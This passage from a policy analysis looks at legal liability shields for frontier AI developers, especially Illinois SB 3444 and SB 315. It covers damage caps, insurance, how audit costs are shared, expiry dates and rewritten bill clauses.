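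A shield could also help unusual companies by letting them design their own conditions. Utah does this for data breaches, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, by accepting a company's own reasonable security program in place of the listed frameworks. An open-weight developer might need this option because it cannot monitor what users do. But people agree less about what counts as reasonable in AI, so a regulator would have to approve each plan before the model's release.

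### How much protection, and who pays the victims

A flat cap on damages is worth most to large companies. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment, a $100 million cap saves a developer with several billion dollars about $9 million a year on average. A company with $50 million saves nothing, because it couldn't pay even the capped amount. Setting the cap as a share of revenue would fix that, but people harmed by a small company would then collect very little.

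Immunity saves small developers the most in legal fees, while a presumption lets victims use evidence such as the testers' warning in the building firm's case. As a compromise, a certified developer could ask for an early ruling on the presumption if it first handed over the auditor's full report and every internal safety warning about the model.

Required insurance ensures that victims can collect something and gives the insurer a reason to monitor the developer. It also removes the advantage a small company gets from being judgment-proof, which is good for the public but could price the company out. At a 1 percent yearly risk, $50 million of cover would cost at least $0.5 million a year. Cover for the whole $1 billion would cost at least $10 million, or two-thirds of what the entrant with $100 million in sales earns before compliance. If insurers refused to sell the cover, the condition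 would shut the company out. A modest first layer for everyone, with a shared pool above it as in nuclear power, would be easier to afford if companies paid into the pool according to their sales.

### Sharing the cost of checks

A common fund could pay for small developers' audits. It could also pay for everyone's, so that auditors don't depend on the companies they check, as in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois already has part of such a system. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), SB 315 lets a state agency charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of running the act. Each pays a "pro rata" share, a term the act doesn't define.

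How developers split the cost of shared safety testing matters for competition. Suppose the testing costs $6 million and three developers have revenues of $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million, and the smallest pays ten times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. If they pay in proportion to revenue, they owe $4 million, $1.6 million and $0.4 million. Large developers could fairly object that they would be paying to test their competitors' products. Public funding avoids that objection. One failed Illinois bill, listed in Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would have set up a public cloud computing service for safe AI development, and such a service could also run safety tests.

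Accepting another jurisdiction's checks saves small companies from paying twice, but it can let developers choose the weakest set of rules. SB 3444 would accept compliance with any "substantially similar" state law, and it appoints nobody to decide which laws qualify. A Massachusetts proposal that both chambers passed in July 2026 would require developers to update their risk reports every 180 days and to have their models evaluated by outsiders after each report. California requires no outside audit, so a developer with a choice would pick California.

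The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem in SB 315. The state agency names the federal rules it accepts, and those rules must require audits and incident reports at least as strict as Illinois's. A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also violates the Illinois act. This still leaves out companies too small for the other law to cover, so a shield should let them opt in to that law's duties.

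### Updating the conditions and ending the shield

A shield whose conditions never change would protect developers for following outdated practice. Ohio deals with this by tying its shield to outside frameworks and giving companies one year to meet each revision. Texas allows at least a year, and longer if the new standard sets a later starting date. Several new AI models may come out in a year, before a revised test applies, but a small company can't rewrite its safety program every month. A reasonable rule would give large developers three months and small ones a year, except when a revision deals with a danger that testers have already found in released models.

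An independent body also has to write the revisions. NIST doesn't sell the products its security framework covers, but the obvious starting point for an AI standard would be the largest developers' own practices.

If a shield has an expiry date, its supporters have to come back with evidence to renew it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a time limit in a related setting, a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. An expiry date can also favor large developers, which can afford to lobby for renewal, while a start-up may hesitate to pay for certification that could soon be worthless. The law also has to settle what happens when a model released under the shield causes harm after the shield ends. The simplest rule is to keep covering every model released before the expiry date for as long as its developer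 monitors it.

### Judging SB 3444 step by step

Steptoe's tracker lists SB 3444 as failed, but the bill is still worth judging in full because other states may try something similar. Fathom, the group behind California's SB 813, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it expected bills like its own in other states.

SB 3444 is generous to developers. A company that has trained a frontier model would owe nothing for negligence in the worst disasters, in return for two summary documents or the use of a shortcut. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), a post on an Illinois political news site, says that the bill would likely cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The only condition involving a state official is that a developer using the shortcut for federal testing agreements must certify to the attorney general that it has signed one. A false certificate would violate the act,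 but the Illinois General Assembly's text sets no penalty.

The documents would cost very little compared with training a model. Even if a newcomer spent $400,000 on them, the earlier estimate for documentation and quality management, that would be 0.4 percent of a $100 million training run. Any company that qualifies has paid for a run of roughly that size, so the cost of meeting the conditions is very unlikely to exclude anyone.

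The legal protection is also worth little because it applies only in Illinois. By the earlier estimate, it would save an incumbent about $0.4 million a year and a small newcomer almost nothing. The result is similar if the disaster strikes one state at random instead of spreading across the country. A federal copy of the bill would save the incumbent 25 times as much, or $10 million a year.

The bill's effect on entry therefore comes from its wording. The eligibility rule and the waiver for similar models both favor incumbents, but neither is likely to keep a newcomer out, because the waiver saves little and there is no certificate for customers to require.

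The bill would do almost nothing for safety in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws now work as a national standard because developers release their models across the country. Large developers would therefore have to publish most of this material even without the bill. The bill would barely change their incentives, since it removes only about 4 percent of the damages they might owe, but Illinois victims would lose their negligence claims entirely.

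The evidence of capture is weaker than OpenAI's early support for the bill suggests. In May 2026, as Capitol Fax reports, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said that OpenAI had backed the bill for its coordinated approach to safety and had said nothing about the shield. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text, because the documents in SB 3444 are only conditions for the shield, and without it the bill would require nothing of anyone. Still, publicly giving up a benefit is poor evidence that a company captured the legislature. Public opinion was also hostile to the shield. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed the bill, said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though that wording encourages people to say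 no.

The bill would hardly affect the race between developers. In the two-developer game, a 4 percent cut in damages changes the developers' behavior only if they are already close to a threshold. For example, if damages fell from 340 to about 326, two developers that might both have been careful would both race. A federal version would be much more dangerous because it would remove most of the damages a fast developer faces.

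SB 3444 would probably not have entrenched anyone, but it was still a bad bargain for Illinois.

### Three clauses rewritten

The waiver and the eligibility rule are easy to repair. The exchange of immunity for documents needs a larger change:

| Clause | As filed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Add: "or who materially modifies a frontier model and supplies it to others. Such a developer shall evaluate its own changes and may rely on the original developer's evaluation for the rest." |
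| Waiver for similar models | A developer can skip both documents if it has already evaluated a similar frontier model | "A developer may rely on an earlier evaluation of any frontier model, including another company's, if an independent evaluator confirms in writing that the new model is not materially more dangerous. The developer shall publish the confirmation." |
| Protection | No liability, unless intentional or reckless, for a developer that publishes two documents | "If an evaluator assigned by the Attorney General confirms that a developer tested for critical harms and follows its protocol, including after release, a court shall presume that the developer took reasonable care. A plaintiff may rebut the presumption with a preponderance of the evidence. Large frontier developers shall fund the evaluators in proportion to revenue." |

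Under the new terms, companies that build on other developers' models can qualify for the shield, and victims keep a claim they can win. A newcomer would still pay about $400,000 for documentation, but the fund would cover the expensive part. The waiver no longer favors incumbents, since a first-time developer could rely on the evaluation of a competitor's model if it could get access. Safety improves because an outsider checks the work, and the risk of capture falls because developers can't choose the outsider.

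The shield is probably worth too little to attract many developers. If the presumption defeats one claim in four, it saves an incumbent about $0.1 million a year in Illinois, which might not cover the staff time for an evaluation. A newcomer would get almost no legal benefit, so it would join only if the evaluator's approval won it at least $2.7 million in sales, assuming 15 cents of profit per dollar. That is far less than the $23 million it would need if it paid $4 million for a certificate, so some newcomers might join for commercial reasons. With so few likely members, the rewritten bill would do little to help or hurt competition.

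Congress could offer more. A federal presumption of the same strength would be worth about $2.5 million a year to the incumbent for catastrophes alone. To help the newcomer, the presumption would also have to cover everyday injuries. A company that faces a $5 million judgment every two years would save about $0.6 million a year on those and $0.1 million on catastrophes, which together is more than its documents cost. A state that wants outside checks on the largest developers will do better to require them, as Illinois did in SB 315, than to encourage them with a shield that those developers barely need.

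A state shield might not last long. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Such a law might have triggered the clause in SB 3444 that ends the shield when federal rules overlap with it.

### Warning signs after a shield becomes law

Five figures would show early on whether a shield was favoring the largest developers or failing to improve safety. Each could also have an innocent explanation:

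| What to track | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a certificate | Only the original incumbents do after two years, or small applicants give up halfway | Small companies face few lawsuits worth avoiding |
| Audit prices | Small developers pay more than large ones for a similar model | Their records are in worse order |
| Insurance terms | Insurers refuse uncertified companies, or charge them far more than their claims justify | Uncertified companies really are riskier |
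| New developers per year | The number falls and stays low | Training has become more expensive |
| Incident rates | Certified models cause as many serious incidents per user as uncertified ones | Certified companies report more honestly |

SB 315 would supply only some of these figures. The state will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed the required statements, but a newcomer won't appear on it until its revenue passes $500 million. Developers must publish a redacted audit report but not the auditor's fee. From 2029 the state must also report each year on critical safety incidents, but the data will be anonymized and combined, so nobody outside the government could compare certified companies with the others. Adding up reports from several states won't solve this, because their rules differ. Levi and colleagues note that California gives developers 15 days to report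 an incident while Illinois gives them 72 hours, and that New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 victims while Illinois's starts at 50.

A shield bill should therefore create a register that lists every applicant, including those who withdraw, along with the price of each audit and the number of incidents per certified model. Ohio and Texas have no such register.

The number of new developers is the slowest signal. Suppose three companies a year would normally train their first frontier model. Chance alone would produce a year with one or none about 20 percent of the time, but a three-year total of three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. A legislature that sets an expiry date should allow at least three years before the first review. In the meantime, it can ask companies that withdrew their applications why they did.
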